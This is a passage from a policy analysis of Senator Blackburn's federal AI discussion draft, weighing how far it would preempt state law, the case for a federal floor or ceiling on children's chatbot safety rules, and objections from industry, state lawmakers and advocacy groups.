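Blackburn also wrote that the draft would give companies and researchers the "regulatory certainty" they need. It would settle some questions, such as whether an AI system counts as a product under the federal liability rules, but it would leave much to later rules. For example, the March draft requires the Commission to set the size thresholds at which a company becomes a "covered entity". It lists annual revenue above $500 million, or processing more than a million people's data in a year, as possible thresholds.

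The Commission would have 18 months to issue guidance on when a social media platform should know that a user is a minor. The platform's duties toward minors would begin at the end of those 18 months, so companies might have little time to apply the guidance before they have to comply. The guidance also would not bind the courts or the Commission itself.

It is also unclear whether Section 1701 covers AI-specific statutes. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by adding a rule of interpretation. According to Jung, Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". This rule would make the draft more predictable but not more uniform.

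Section 801 requires bias audits only for viewpoint and political discrimination, although Blackburn wrote that the audits would prevent discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation". As written, the section would add an audit separate from the ones New York City already requires. If it also covered race and sex, it could set a national minimum for New York City's audits, and employers might be able to use one audit to comply with both laws.

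Some of Senator Blackburn's supporters claim more for the bill than she does. No title preempts state laws against algorithmic discrimination, so Illinois could continue to bar employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Yet in her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Article III Project, says Trump's order set out to end the 50-state patchwork and stop "coercive 'algorithmic discrimination' mandates", and that the bill "puts that vision into action".

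### Is a floor the right choice?

The best case for a floor is that states act faster than Congress. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety in the House, told Mitchell that she would "prefer to see a floor rather than a ceiling" because states are "way more nimble" in responding to parents. Ariel Fox Johnson, a digital policy consultant, gave Duball a more political reason, that lawmakers might understand that a federal ceiling on children's safety would be very difficult when states had passed so many laws and Congress so few.

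Their argument fits the recent history. The Senate passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it stalled in the House. California enacted its first companion-chatbot law in 2025 and replaced the rules for minors with much stricter ones in 2026. If Congress had set a ceiling in 2024, it would have written rules for companion chatbots before most legislators had thought about them.

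But the same history shows why companies want a federal ceiling. A company that designed its service around California's 2025 rules for minors has to redesign it for 2027. With a floor, any state can force another redesign, and the company can't predict when the rules will stop changing.

A floor also protects people whose own states have done nothing. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues that without a federal duty, parents must anticipate each new way a chatbot might manipulate or endanger their child. Title I would create such a duty for users of every age. This supports having federal rules, but a ceiling could protect those families too if Congress set it high enough. The case for letting states go further depends on doubting that Congress would set the right level and keep it up to date, which seems reasonable given how long the Kids Online Safety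 Act has taken.

### Too much regulation, or too little left to the states?

Critics who favor lighter regulation object that the draft would impose heavy federal duties without the uniformity that might have made up for them. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar dismissed the draft as a "mood board" of grievances with Big Tech. Brian McMillan of the Computer & Communications Industry Association took no position on the bill when he spoke to Duball, but warned against "unworkable provisions that unnecessarily hinder innovation".

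Leong, who expects most state AI laws to survive, also criticized the federal testing program. She told Duball that no US regulator, even in medicine or defense, had ever made companies surrender all their intellectual property to operate. That is somewhat overstated, since Title VI would not transfer ownership of a model, and drug companies already give regulators confidential manufacturing details. But model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to hand them over.

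For large developers, the text supports this criticism. The four-state company would gain duties in at least eight areas and lose none, and it would be following more rulebooks than before. That doesn't settle whether the draft is a bad bill, because someone who thinks chatbots need stricter rules could accept the extra burden.

Other critics worry that federal law would take too much power from the states. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt state laws, according to Jung. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* includes the similar argument that states should be able to enact "commonsense safeguards". In Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), lawmakers from states with leading AI laws object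 to the White House Framework.

These objections are much weaker against Blackburn's draft, which would leave most state child-safety laws alone because states could give children greater protection. Duball nonetheless describes the draft as running counter to Trump's executive order, under which the administration's own proposal would also leave those laws alone. The draft would restrict states only narrowly. They could not create new claims over digital replicas in expressive works, and their attorneys general could not base a state-law case on a breach of the federal duty of care for social media.

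States would also lose the freedom to be more permissive, as California is about teenagers' use of companion chatbots. *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, raises a related concern about "identity-gated access" and federal control of AI development. "Identity-gated access" fairly describes Title V, which would make every chatbot user prove their age. The concern about federal control of development is exaggerated, because Title VI sets no safety standard that a model must pass. The magazine's complaint is mainly about federal power over people and companies, which Congress can expand without repealing any state law.

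Calli Schroder of the privacy group EPIC told Duball that the draft was weaker for trying to please both Trump and people worried about the harm AI already causes. Her charge that it "enshrines industry interests" is hard to reconcile with its liability rules or its position on copyright, but she is right about the competing audiences. Blackburn lists among her coalition both Davis, who wants to end the state patchwork, and the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, opposes preempting state AI laws. The draft would probably lose Carson's support if it set a clear ceiling on state regulation, and Davis's if it explicitly promised to preserve state AI statutes.
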